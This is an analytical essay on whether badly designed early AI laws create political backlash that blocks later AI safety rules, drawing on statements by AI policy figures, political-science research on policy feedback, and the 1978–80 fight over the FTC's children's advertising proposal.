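# Backlash against poorly designed AI rules and its cost to later safety efforts

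## The argument that bad early rules make later safety rules harder to pass

Between 2021 and 2025, the European Union, California, Colorado and New York all took up broad laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The gravest harms that supporters of regulation feared, such as an AI system helping an amateur make a biological weapon, had not yet happened. Rules written that early rest partly on forecasts, so they may bind people who pose no danger or require precautions that turn out to be useless. One political objection is that bad early rules also make enemies who will still be there when lawmakers need better ones.

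Backlash here means organised or popular opposition to a rule or proposal that aims to reverse it or prevent others like it. The backlash argument is that poor early AI rules make good later ones less likely, so lawmakers should wait or ask for less. A rule can be poor because it is overbroad, binding many people or products that do not pose the risk it is meant to reduce. It can also be badly targeted, placing duties on the wrong actors or activities or missing the source of the risk.

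Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and favours regulation, made this argument in a November 2024 interview (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He expected that under a poorly targeted rule, companies would hire ten lawyers to fill out forms, run tests on things that were clearly not dangerous, and conclude that the safety risks themselves were nonsense. After six months of this there would be a groundswell, and then "a durable consensus against regulation". He warned advocates that "the worst enemy of those who want real accountability is badly designed regulation".

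The mechanism is plausible because people can see the paperwork a rule requires but not a catastrophe it has prevented. Most firms therefore first experience AI safety law as a burden, and if that burden seems pointless, they have no other experience to weigh against it. If AI models are weak when the early rule passes and become dangerous some years later, the early rule prevents little. If it also keeps the later rule from passing, its supporters have given up a valuable law for a nearly worthless one. People who take AI risk seriously have the most reason to worry about this, because they are the ones who want the later law.

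In the same interview, Amodei still called for action in 2025 and said he would be worried if the year ended with nothing done. He wanted a "surgical" rule that targeted the serious risks and that companies could comply with. The backlash argument can therefore support either delay or restraint in what the rules require. If careful drafting avoids the backlash, lawmakers do not need to wait. His prediction also needs checking against cases, since Anthropic would have to obey the rules and he offered little history in support. His closest example was European regulation. He called some of it unnecessarily burdensome, naming GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and said he understood why people who had seen it start out opposed to AI rules.

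### The chain of causes

Amodei's prediction contains a chain of five claims about cause and effect, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Design faults: the rule is overbroad or badly targeted. This is false if the provisions that opponents attack are not in the text, or if they bind the right people at a modest cost. Amodei thought that most of the public objections to SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk, were "mostly nonsense". Some opponents warned that companies would leave the state, for example, when the bill covered any company doing business there.
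2. Visible costs: the faults cost people time and money, or make the rule look absurd. This is false if opposition peaks before anyone has had to comply, because people are then reacting to a prediction of costs, which opponents can make about a good rule too.
3. Countermobilisation: those who expect to lose from the rule organise groups, money and votes against it. This is false as a consequence of bad design if the same groups had organised already, or if they fight careful and careless rules equally hard.
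4. Spillover: opposition spreads from the faulty rule to other safety rules with different aims or contents. This is false if opponents of one rule accept or even support the others. Spillover can also start among supporters. The law professor Kevin Frazier said on a Lawfare podcast that SB 1047 "became a litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community, which is one way for a dispute about a text to become a dispute between camps.
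5. Loss: legislatures reject later safety rules, weaken them or forbid them. In the United States a ban can take the form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. This link is false if comparable or stronger rules pass afterwards in the same places, or if they fail for unrelated reasons such as a change of government.

A chain of this kind can be more doubtful than it feels, even when every step sounds likely, because the whole chain is less probable than any of its links. If, for illustration, each of the five links had an 80 per cent probability of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

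Even an intact chain does not settle what lawmakers should do. Write p_w for the probability that an adequate safety rule arrives in time if they wait, and p_e for the same probability if they first pass a flawed one. Let V be the value of the adequate rule, and b the protection that the flawed rule gives in the meantime, net of its costs. Waiting is better, on this reckoning, only if

(p_w − p_e) × V > b.

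Amodei warns that a bad rule lowers p_e, but p_w matters just as much. If the opposition would have formed whatever the rule contained, or if no legislature is going to offer the better rule, then p_w is also low and the flawed rule can do little to reduce the better rule's chances.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib replied to writers who feared AI disasters but opposed both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, a similar bill in New York. They complained that the bills used vague terms, burdened small firms and relied on understaffed enforcers. Salib answered that these complaints apply to nearly any law and that the average AI bill is far worse on each count, so defeating a targeted bill probably leads to a worse law or none. He also responded to complaints that the bills were state rather than federal law, but he did not discuss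 whether they would provoke a backlash. His argument is therefore relevant to p_w but does not address p_e.

### Who has claimed a backlash, and who has not

People who advise delay often have different reasons for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who earlier worked at OpenAI, has come close to the backlash argument without quite making it. In 2019 OpenAI built GPT-2, a language model that was strong for its day, and at first released it only in part because the staff feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) found that all these misuses had come about, but mostly with much better systems, much later than expected and, so far, with less effect. He concluded that people who understand a technology may foresee what will happen but still have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He called this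 a big problem when they use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

Clark also described a counterreaction, in which other groups built and released models comparable to GPT-2, including Salesforce's CTRL. He suspects that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, since some wanted to prove the company wrong. He saw the same danger in policy, where advocates who think the future is at stake may overlook how unpopular their ideas are, and so "create and equip an army" of opponents now. Clark did not say that this opposition would make later safety laws fail, and the GPT-2 story could not have shown that it would, because it is one episode told by a participant who is guessing at other people's motives. He has since listed the essay among the times he was publicly "unsure" about his policy positions.

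In *Import AI 410* (2025), Clark asked readers to imagine a senior policymaker, already busy with a war and inflation, who hears from a worried young expert that AI may end the world within two years. Changing the law would use up much of the policymaker's political capital. Allies would be attacked as both too weak and too strong, and if the law passed, opponents would scrutinize its consequences for years. Even success would be invisible, because the policymaker would have averted a catastrophe that few people had heard of and fewer believed in. These difficulties are a reason one reform might discourage the next, but they apply to well-drafted laws as much as to bad ones. Clark's scenario therefore supports the view that passing AI laws uses up political capital, but does little to show that bad drafting is the reason.

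Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the case for waiting in 2024 without any claim of backlash. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his own newsletter, was part of the dispute over SB 1047, which he considered premature. By his account most supporters of the bill agreed that existing models did not pose the threats they had in mind. To believe that waiting would nonetheless be fatal, he argued, one has to believe several things together:

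- that models will leap from harmless to catastrophic;
- that the dangerous ones will be out of control, through open release, a careless developer or a malicious one;
- that governments will stay indifferent during the 6 to 18 months in which this happens.

Ball found the leap quite believable, the loss of control unlikely and the indifference not credible. He pointed to how quickly the federal government had taken control of daily life during the pandemic, and said he had never seen America's governments more primed to regulate anything.

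That last premise is hard to reconcile with the backlash argument, so a case for waiting can rest on one or the other but hardly on both. If frightened governments act hard and fast whatever came before, an early blunder does little lasting damage, because the new evidence will outweigh the old embarrassment. If an early blunder can use up the political will to regulate, the option of acting later is less secure than Ball supposed.

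By 2025 Ball supported SB 53, the California law that succeeded SB 1047. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it had not been a "lightning rod of controversy" like its predecessor, although the state, the sponsoring senator and the subject were the same. Of the observations in these essays and interviews, this one most directly supports the importance of design. But the comparison is far from clean, because the two sides understood each other better by then, and Ball himself had concluded from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, that large gains in ability were close.

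Amodei's account of the cause had also shifted by January 2026. He had blamed paperwork in the interview, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he blamed rhetoric, which a better-drafted bill would not have fixed. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top of the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action that the evidence did not justify. He thought this made a backlash inevitable, and that the issue then became polarised and gridlocked. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the passage basically blames the backlash on the people who were worried. A commentator at Lawfare welcomed Amodei's approach as a safeguard against premature action, even though Amodei asks in the same essay for limited rules now, while evidence for or against stronger ones accumulates.

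### Three other reasons to wait

The reason closest to Ball's own is that too little is known yet. According to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, he argued in another 2024 essay that it is "backwards" to punish developers for bad outcomes before there are reasonable technical standards for a properly functioning model. In his later 80,000 Hours interview, he gave the example of future systems that may learn new skills on the job. If they do it by holding more text in working memory, regulators can treat them much like present ones, but if they do it by continually changing their own weights, the risks are of another kind. Lawmakers writing rules now would have to guess which method those systems will use. This objection would hold even if a wrong guess annoyed nobody, but it weakens as more becomes known. Amodei had shared it, but by June 2026, in *Policy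 on the AI Exponential*, he was calling for binding tests.

Lost innovation is a separate harm. Clark's cautionary example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American agency that licenses reactors, which appears to have discouraged their construction. A rule can do this damage for decades without provoking a movement to repeal it.

People often cite the difficulty of repeal alongside backlash, although the two imply opposite things about whether a bad rule will last. Clark wrote that "policy is a ratchet" because governments rarely hand power back, so whatever power they receive today is the least they will have in future. Ball argued that regulation "invites path dependency" and may lock society into a bad arrangement. On this view, early rules will last and grow, and repeals should be rare. Someone who fears backlash should instead expect opponents to bring down an early rule and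 others with it, through repeals, bans and abandoned bills. Both can happen if a bad law stays in force while legislators refuse to pass another.

### Two families of AI rules

The term "AI rules" has so far covered laws that have little in common. Frontier safety rules aim to prevent catastrophic harm and apply to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. One example is the RAISE bill that Salib defended in June 2025. It applied to developers whose spending on training had reached $100 million. They had to publish a written plan for keeping their strongest models safe and secure, and to adopt appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. Developers would choose their own safeguards, and the state attorney general could sue a developer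 that had none. Transparency laws, a milder type, require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents without giving any official the power to approve or block a model.

High-risk use rules cover AI used in regulated products or in decisions about people, such as hiring, credit or housing decisions. Under Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, a company that used an AI system to help make hiring decisions had to complete an impact assessment of that system every year. The requirement was meant to prevent unfair treatment of applicants. Those who must comply with high-risk use rules include ordinary employers, lenders and landlords. Most of them have never trained a model, and they vastly outnumber frontier developers.

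Frontier safety rules need some way to pick out the models they cover, and legislators have mostly used a training-compute threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

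where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26 FLOP. That is the figure in both SB 1047 and SB 53.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and small firms fall far below such a threshold. But the threshold measures computation rather than danger. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and roughly calculates that it cost about $250 five years later. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware, which doesn't change the FLOP count, but the rest came from better algorithms, which reach the same ability with fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. Ball expects compute thresholds to "age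 really poorly". Some legislators have added a test of company size, and Amodei notes that SB 53 and the final RAISE Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Such limits make it hard to argue truthfully that a frontier safety rule burdens ordinary startups, although opponents can still persuade people that it does.

Much of the backlash since 2024 has been against high-risk use rules, while Amodei fears losing frontier safety rules. The backlash argument therefore depends heavily on spillover from one kind of rule to the other. A Colorado employer who resents assessing a hiring tool has no obvious stake in whether an AI company must publish its plans for preventing a biological attack. That resentment would hurt the second rule only if lawmakers, lobbyists or voters treated both as "AI regulation". Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, criticizes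 treating AI as a single object of governance because he worries that any one risk can then justify sweeping oversight of everything. Treating AI this way would also let any one foolish rule discredit all the others.

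## When laws create their own opponents: findings from political science

The fear that one AI law could hurt the chances of the next concerns a form of policy feedback, the effect of an adopted or proposed law on the politics of later laws. Political scientists first developed the idea by studying pensions and other welfare programmes, where laws mostly built public support. The ten-year fight over the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 health care reform, was a reminder that a large programme can also create opposition. Several of the better measurements of how laws create opposition now come from climate policy.

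### How a law builds support

In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a review of research on policy feedback, Pierson (1993) noted that interest groups often form after a law rather than before it. His clearest example is the veterans of the American Civil War, who organised to demand more after Congress's early increases to their pensions.

A law also becomes harder to undo as people arrange their lives around it. Since 1939, Social Security, the American pension system, has paid pensioners from the contributions of current workers. Replacing it with private savings would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself, and Ronald Reagan could not overcome this obstacle. Margaret Thatcher succeeded in Britain because its earnings-related pension scheme was too new to have created the same problem. By this reasoning, an AI law is easiest to undo in its first years, before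 companies have adapted to it.

New agencies and trained officials can help too. When the Depression came, Sweden already had people who ran public works, and the government built on their experience to create larger job programmes. Britain already had unemployment insurance offices and found it easier to expand benefits. Pierson considers the evidence for this kind of feedback the thinnest of all, but it matters for AI because the backlash argument leaves it out. If a clumsy early law paid for staff who could test models, later lawmakers could draw on that staff. This would raise the chance of an adequate rule, although the early law's paperwork would still lower it.

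### How a law makes enemies

Self-undermining feedback occurs when a law's costs or failures strengthen its opponents. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that such feedback is probably very common, though its effects depend on the political setting. A law may impose unforeseen losses on groups that are already organised. Politicians may then campaign on those losses if they find that voters resent a loss more than they value an equal gain. A law can also lose support because an alternative appears. For example, a company that had tolerated state AI rules may turn against them once Congress proposes to ban them altogether.

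The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s had a more lasting effect. Many of them applied across industries, whereas earlier rules had typically dealt with one industry at a time. In the political scientist David Vogel's account, which Pierson uses, this made executives in unrelated businesses aware of what they had in common. They founded or revived organisations that could speak for all of them, including the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. Such countermobilisation can leave behind organisations that go on to fight other laws. But in this account the executives organised because the laws covered many industries, and a well-drafted law with the same breadth would give them the same reason to do so.

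Broken promises also cause trouble, especially when the promise was conspicuous. NASA chose a crewed shuttle over uncrewed alternatives, and its supporters hoped the extra attention would strengthen public backing for the space programme. The same attention made the loss of Challenger far more damaging. A law that politicians sell as the end of dangerous AI would risk similar damage at the first accident.

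Pierson's review also contains a historical case that comes close to the backlash argument. Civil War pensions created a veterans' lobby, but middle-class reformers saw them as a scandalous example of politicians buying votes with public money. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argues that this experience turned the reformers against large federal social programmes and helped to hold such programmes back until the New Deal of the 1930s. If she is right, a badly run programme set back other programmes for decades by alienating people who might otherwise have proposed them, even as the pensions themselves kept growing.

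This is only one historical interpretation, and Pierson is wary of arguments about lessons from past policy in general. People dispute what the lesson was, as Americans still do over Vietnam and the War on Poverty, and they tend to interpret new information to fit what they already believe. He asks researchers to show that the earlier policy changed what people did, rather than merely giving them an explanation for it. The same standard applies to anyone who cites a failed AI law as the reason for opposing the next one.

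### Motive, means and opportunity

Most laws that impose burdens do not provoke a backlash. In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) tries to explain which ones do, using newspaper reports of backlash in the United States from 1960 to 2019 and case studies, including some with little backlash. He argues that backlash requires three conditions at once.

- Motive: people think they stand to lose money, or something else they value, or that the law rewards a group that does not deserve it.
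- Means: they have the money, the organisation and the political knowledge to fight.
- Opportunity: politicians or other groups see an advantage in taking up their cause, and there are institutions in which to pursue it.

The Affordable Care Act met all of these conditions. In a 2024 interview on Trending Globally, *How backlash came to define American politics*, Patashnik pointed to the tax penalty for people without insurance and the cancellation of plans that fell short of the new standards. Doctors, hospitals and pensioners were already organised. Republicans opposed the law as a bloc, and the anger helped them gain more than 60 seats in the House of Representatives in 2010. They later removed some of the most disliked provisions but never repealed the law, and their attempt to do so provoked its own backlash. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, used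 the same law to argue that policies do not always produce feedback effects and that other forces can offset them.

Motive is the only one of the three conditions that depends much on the law's content. Means depend on who the losers are, and opportunity depends mostly on the parties and institutions around them. Even a carefully drafted law can therefore provoke a backlash. This is roughly what happened to the cap-and-trade bill of Obama's first term, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Economists praised it as a cheap way to cut emissions, but the petroleum industry saw a threat to its profits, Tea Party groups saw too much government, and ordinary voters feared higher electricity bills.

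Patashnik says that this backlash contributed to the Democrats' losses in 2010 and stalled federal climate policy for nearly a decade. This is his closest example to what Amodei fears for AI, since an unpopular proposal is supposed to have kept later laws from passing. It shows that a proposal can do this without taking effect, because the higher electricity bills were only a forecast. But Patashnik asserts the size of the effect without measuring it. The House elected in 2010 would have resisted most Democratic climate bills regardless of what happened to cap-and-trade, and health care had also contributed to the Democrats' losses. The cap-and-trade bill was also a poor example of bad design, at least by the standards of the economists who liked it.

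SoRelle (2025), in her review of *Countermobilization*, admires the book but questions how much of what it describes is backlash. Groups that expect to lose money have always lobbied, and she doubts that calling this backlash adds anything. She suggests keeping the word for reactions to a loss of status, such as that of conservatives in North Carolina who fought protections for transgender people although they were not losing any money or benefits. If a company fights an AI rule because of what it would cost the company, it will fight a better-written rule with the same cost just as hard, and the first rule's poor design will not have added to the opposition. SoRelle also remarks that few studies of policy feedback follow a law all the way from its passage to later attempts at reform. Studies that did so could test the backlash argument.

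### The public as a thermostat

Support for new laws can also fall without anyone being angry. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to the device that switches off the heating once a room is warm enough. His model is

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level it has, and R is its demand for more. When lawmakers deliver what people asked for, P rises and R falls. People have not changed their minds, they have simply received some of what they wanted.

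A small invented example shows why this is easy to confuse with backlash. Let the amount of AI regulation run from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Preferred level (P*) | Actual level (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new law | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After a moderate law | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| After a law that goes too far | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| After a moderate law that provokes a backlash | 45 | 55 | −10 |

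A pollster who asks whether the government should do more or less about AI would get the same answer in the last two rows, that the public now wants less. The two cases differ if the legislature repeals the law and P goes back to 40. Demand then returns to 20 if the law had merely gone too far, but only to 5 if there was a backlash, because people now want less regulation than they did at the start. Only a fall caused by backlash does lasting harm to later laws. A poll showing less appetite for AI regulation after a law passes is weak evidence of backlash, because a successful law would produce the same result.

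To test the model, Wlezien used annual surveys that asked Americans whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount in various areas. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and compared yearly changes in this figure with what Congress appropriated from 1977 to 1991. Each extra 1 per cent of defence money, after inflation, went with a fall of 2.70 points in net support for more defence spending. The result rests on only 15 yearly observations, but it still held when he excluded the two years with the largest increases.

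The response to social spending was much weaker, at 0.18 points for each 1 per cent. People reacted to the total for all the social programmes Wlezien studied, and mostly not to the separate budgets for cities, schools, health or the environment. Their reaction spread across all the programmes. Wlezien's explanation is that people hear in general terms that social programmes are growing or shrinking but rarely learn which one.

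This matters for AI because it describes a mild form of spillover. If voters know only that their state has "regulated AI", a law on hiring software could reduce their support for a law on catastrophic risk. The effect would be small if it matched the one for social spending, where a 10 per cent rise in the total lowered net support for each programme by about 1.8 points. That effect also tended to wear off, as net support for more social spending rose by about 2 points a year when appropriations were flat and everything else in the model was unchanged. Public opinion may not respond to rules as it does to budgets, which are easier to study because they are set every year and measured in dollars.

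According to other research, the model works best on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, separates issues where opinion rises and falls but is roughly where it started after fifty years from issues where it changes permanently. The backlash Amodei predicted would have to be a lasting change, and he expected it after about six months of pointless compliance. *Reactions to policy action*, by Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues (2025), likewise treats backlash against climate policy as an abrupt reaction that can threaten both a policy's adoption and its survival.

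### Wind farms, banned cars and gay marriage

Most people in Ontario supported action on climate change, but the provincial government's wind turbines had to be built near some residents. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, treated the placement of those turbines as a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control create something like treatment and control groups. Simply comparing places with and without turbines would mislead if developers had avoided hostile districts, so she followed the same places over time and, in a separate analysis, used differences in siting that had no other connection with voting.

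Ontario's governing Liberals lost 4 to 10 per cent of their vote share in places with wind turbines, and the losses extended about 3 kilometres from the turbines. Voters also seemed to know which level of government was responsible. The effect was large among people who lived nearby, but few people did. After the October 2011 election, Mann (2011) reported in *Did wind turbines blow rural Liberal seats away?* that the Liberals lost more than half of their seats in southwestern Ontario, including those of the agriculture and environment ministers. They still won enough seats elsewhere to form a minority government.

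Nova Scotia also built wind farms, but they met less opposition. A survey of 240 people in the two provinces, with 54 interviews, found that Ontario residents were three times as likely to oppose local turbines. In *Let's create climate policy that will survive elections*, published in Canadian Manufacturing, the researchers attributed the difference to party politics. In Ontario the Liberals had introduced wind power, and supporters of the other parties turned against it. In Nova Scotia the Conservatives had introduced it, which made it hard for the Liberals and the New Democrats to object later. This fits Patashnik's third condition well, because the turbines were much the same in both provinces but opponents in Nova Scotia lacked the political opportunity. However, the provinces differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggests that party politics was the cause but can't rule out other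 explanations.

In *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2024) studied how people voted after Milan banned polluting cars. Half of the owners of banned vehicles lost at least 3,750 euros. Owners became significantly more likely to vote for Lega, a right-wing populist party that had attacked the ban as a "radical-chic-leftist" initiative that punished ordinary people. Those who received compensation from the local government did not. Colantone and colleagues conclude that the owners objected to the cost and had not turned against environmentalism. This is evidence against the idea that a costly rule discredits its whole cause, although compensated owners may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their votes.

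Gay rights are a useful contrast because opponents of same-sex marriage do not lose money when it becomes legal. Any backlash would have to come from values or status, the kind of motive that SoRelle considers most distinctive. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) looked for a backlash using online experiments, natural experiments and large surveys. They found no sign that advances in gay rights made opinion more hostile, even among groups already inclined to dislike gay people. Their result concerns public opinion, but an organised group can raise money and fight a reform in court even when opinion is unchanged or moving in the reform's favour.

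### Punishing the authors or punishing the cause

None of these studies shows voters turning against a second law because they disliked the first. Stokes measured votes for the party that had put up the turbines. The Milan study tested for a wider turn against environmentalism and found none. Ontario's record is also evidence against opposition spreading easily from one policy to another. The province closed its coal-fired power stations, which was the largest single cut in Canada's greenhouse gas emissions. In *Do the costs of wind power outweigh its benefits for Ontario?*, McGrath notes that no party in the provincial legislature seriously proposes to reverse the closures, although people often discuss coal and wind together.

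Still, voters who only want to punish a government may end up changing other policies too. In the 2018 Ontario election, the Progressive Conservatives under Doug Ford blamed the province's green energy law for high electricity prices and promised to cancel cap-and-trade, a separate climate policy. The governing Liberals fell from about 40 per cent of the vote in 2014 to about 20 per cent. People who voted for Ford's party only because they were angry about electricity prices thus helped elect a government that also opposed carbon pricing.

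Whatever anger the earlier turbine policies had caused, it had not made carbon pricing unelectable. Until a few months before the election, the Progressive Conservatives were led by Patrick Brown, who supported a carbon tax that would return its revenue to the public, and he was comfortably ahead in the polls. Brown resigned over allegations of sexual misconduct, and the party's position changed with its leader. The later law was at risk because of who won office and what that person had chosen to oppose, which is much less predictable than a general loss of faith in climate policy.

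### What this predicts for AI rules

Voters respond to a law only if they notice an outcome and can connect it to government action. The political scientist Douglas Arnold calls these conditions visibility and traceability, and Pierson uses them to explain why some policies provoke a public reaction and others pass unnoticed. A safety law's paperwork is both visible and traceable, but a catastrophe the law prevents is neither, and even a researcher would struggle to show that it would otherwise have happened. Legislators also prefer programmes whose benefits come early and whose burdens come late, while a frontier safety rule imposes its burdens early and delivers its benefits late.

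Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, argues that laws serving scattered, badly organised groups are the most exposed to attack, because those who gain have little reason or ability to defend them. A rule against AI disasters benefits nearly everyone, but hardly any of them can point to a personal gain, so they make poor allies. An excellent rule in 2030 would have this problem as much as a clumsy one in 2024. Waiting would increase political support only if something made the danger visible in the meantime, and the harm the rule was supposed to prevent would do that most effectively.

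Different types of AI rules impose costs on very different groups. A frontier safety rule puts its direct costs on a handful of rich, well-informed companies that can calculate what they stand to lose, while voters would feel almost no effect. Such a rule would probably lead to lobbying and campaign spending, but little of the local anger that lost the Ontario Liberals their rural seats, unless a party or a company persuades people that the rule will hurt them too.

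Rules on high-risk uses of AI look much more like the regulatory laws of the early 1970s. They affect employers, lenders and landlords at once, which gives unrelated businesses a reason to form a coalition that could well oppose other AI laws too. Some people who benefit from the rules might notice, such as a job applicant who receives an explanation for a rejection, but an applicant who avoids unfair treatment by software because of the rules will usually never find out.

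Transparency laws impose less, so they give opponents a weaker motive. Journalists and researchers who rely on the published safety plans and incident reports would miss them if a legislature repealed the law. Companies that had already paid for the work would have less to gain from repeal, and might prefer that their competitors had to do it as well. These sources of support take time to develop, so a law is especially vulnerable in the months between its passage and its first deadline. During that time, opponents can already describe the costs in detail, but nobody has yet benefited from the law or invested much in complying.

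On this evidence, spillover among voters looks like the weakest part of the backlash argument. Spillover is more plausible among executives who are in the same coalition and among politicians who decide to run against AI regulation as a whole. Both groups could oppose later rules even if the first law was well written, although a badly written one would give them better examples.

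## A complete case: the children's advertising rule and the 1980 law against the Federal Trade Commission

In 1978 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices false advertising and unfair business practices, proposed to restrict television advertising to children. Two years later Congress passed a law that blocked the proposal and also curbed the agency's work on insurance, funerals, product standards, trademarks and farm cooperatives. The episode seems to show every step of the backlash argument, from a badly aimed proposal to the loss of unrelated powers, and enough time has passed to count what the agency lost.

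### Two age groups and three remedies

In the late 1970s American children saw at least 20,000 television commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugared products. Paediatricians told the FTC that tooth decay was the most common childhood illness, and psychologists told it that children aged three to five thought television characters were real and lived inside the set. These figures come from *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Westen, 2006), a talk by the official who had been in charge of developing the proposal. Three advocacy groups had petitioned the agency, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration supported them.

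The remedies depended on the child's age and on the product. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, lists three main ones:

- a ban on all television advertising, for any product, to children too young to understand what advertising is for, which at first meant those under eight;
- a ban on advertising the foods that were worst for teeth to children aged 8 to 11;
- a requirement that companies advertising other sugared foods to these older children also pay for messages about nutrition or health.

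Each would apply to programmes whose audience included "a significant proportion" of children of the relevant age. The FTC had not yet defined that proportion or even written a rule. The General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Impact of Congressional Review on Federal Trade Commission Decisionmaking and Rulemaking Processes* (1982), noted that the agency had only asked for comments on various approaches. Opponents were therefore free to attack the harshest version they could imagine.

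The FTC may act against practices that are deceptive or unfair, and the proposal relied on both grounds. The agency had once stopped advertisers from dressing actors as doctors, because viewers would think that real doctors recommended the product. By similar reasoning, an advertisement deceives a small child who does not know that it is an advertisement. This argument is weaker for a ten-year-old, who can recognize an advertisement for chocolate. The staff argued that such advertisements were still deceptive because they left out the harm. But their main worry about older children was that they could not weigh the immediate pleasure against later damage to their teeth. That is more naturally a complaint about unfairness, since it could apply even to a truthful advertisement.

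Unfairness was also defined very loosely. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, trace the definition then in use to a 1964 FTC rule on cigarettes, which the Supreme Court endorsed in 1972. Under that definition, the agency could consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or oppressive, and whether it caused substantial injury. Michael Pertschuk, who became its chairman in 1977, publicly suggested that rules on such grounds might forbid companies from hiring illegal immigrants or cheating on their taxes. Companies that had never advertised to children therefore had some reason to care whether the FTC won this case.

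### What the "national nanny" editorial cost

The Washington Post attacked the plan in an editorial on 1 March 1978, eight weeks before the FTC published its formal notice. The newspaper agreed that children should eat less sugar but called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". It argued that government should not protect children from their parents' weaknesses, which it considered a governess's job.

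Pertschuk later described the damage in a lecture, *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981). He had judged the proposal fairly safe politically, because few members of Congress would want to side with "junk food" advertisers against children's health. The editorial removed this protection. It came from a liberal newspaper, or as one delighted lobbyist told him, "not from our guys but from their guy", and its mockery of the FTC signalled to Congress that stopping the proceeding would carry little political risk. Pertschuk most regretted losing the defence of the family as an argument, since the government had now replaced the advertisers as the intruder in the home.

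Of Patashnik's three conditions for a backlash, the industries already had the motive and the means, and the editorial gave them the opportunity. They raised $16 million to fight the proposal, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's annual budget. Tom Boggs, the lobbyist who coordinated the campaign, once told Pertschuk that he was about to meet representatives of 32 companies and associations. According to Westen, the opponents included broadcasters, toy makers, the cereal, sugar and candy industries, and farmers who grew wheat for sugared cereals. The cigarette companies did not advertise to children, but they joined because they were convinced that they would be next.

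The opponents also went to court, where a trial judge disqualified Pertschuk from the proceeding for bias because of a speech he had given about children's advertising. He won on appeal but withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair, which left four commissioners to decide.

Pertschuk blamed himself for some of the hostility. He had worked for the Senate Commerce Committee for 14 years and assumed that he still had friends there, so he neglected Congress and left lobbyists to describe him to its members. He once vowed that Congress would have to break his arm before he gave up the proceeding. He took nearly a year to visit Joseph Early, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped to decide the FTC's budget. At a hearing in March 1979, Early asked what the agency had ever done for the citizens of Worcester and walked out while Pertschuk struggled to answer. The staff then searched the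 Worcester newspaper and found 15 advertisements that showed some benefit of FTC policy, such as discounts on Levi's jeans. A year later, after a long letter and much effort to win him over, Early praised the agency. Attention could change a member's opinion, but Pertschuk found that many others had already promised their votes to the first lobbyist who reached them.

### How one bill collected many grievances

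In autumn 1979, the Senate Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings at which companies and trade associations complained about the FTC. Pertschuk replied that none of them had criticised a rule that was in force. If he was right, the businesses were reacting to proposals, investigations and pending cases, much as opponents of the cap-and-trade bill later reacted to a forecast.

The House version of the bill would have ended the FTC's work on a rule for funeral homes, its monopoly case against the citrus cooperative Sunkist, and its power to challenge trademarks. The Senate committee's version helped life insurers, cigarette advertisers, the opponents of the children's proposal, and industries that wanted to keep the FTC away from their voluntary product standards. The staff of the Senate Republicans' steering committee invited other businesses to submit their own amendments. Once Congress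 had protected the cereal companies, it was hard to justify refusing dentists and used-car dealers the same protection.

Senator Wendell Ford, who led the Senate's negotiators, wanted all of these favours in the final bill. He calculated that the groups behind them could together muster enough votes to intimidate President Carter or override his veto. This is called logrolling, and it can produce spillover without changing anyone's mind about regulation. A senator who cared only about insurance had a reason to vote for the cereal companies' favour, whatever he thought of the children's advertising proposal.

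The lobbyists were less united than the bill suggested. Those fighting the children's proposal tried to keep the funeral amendment out because they feared that a favour for undertakers would make the whole bill look disreputable. The House still adopted the amendment by about two to one.

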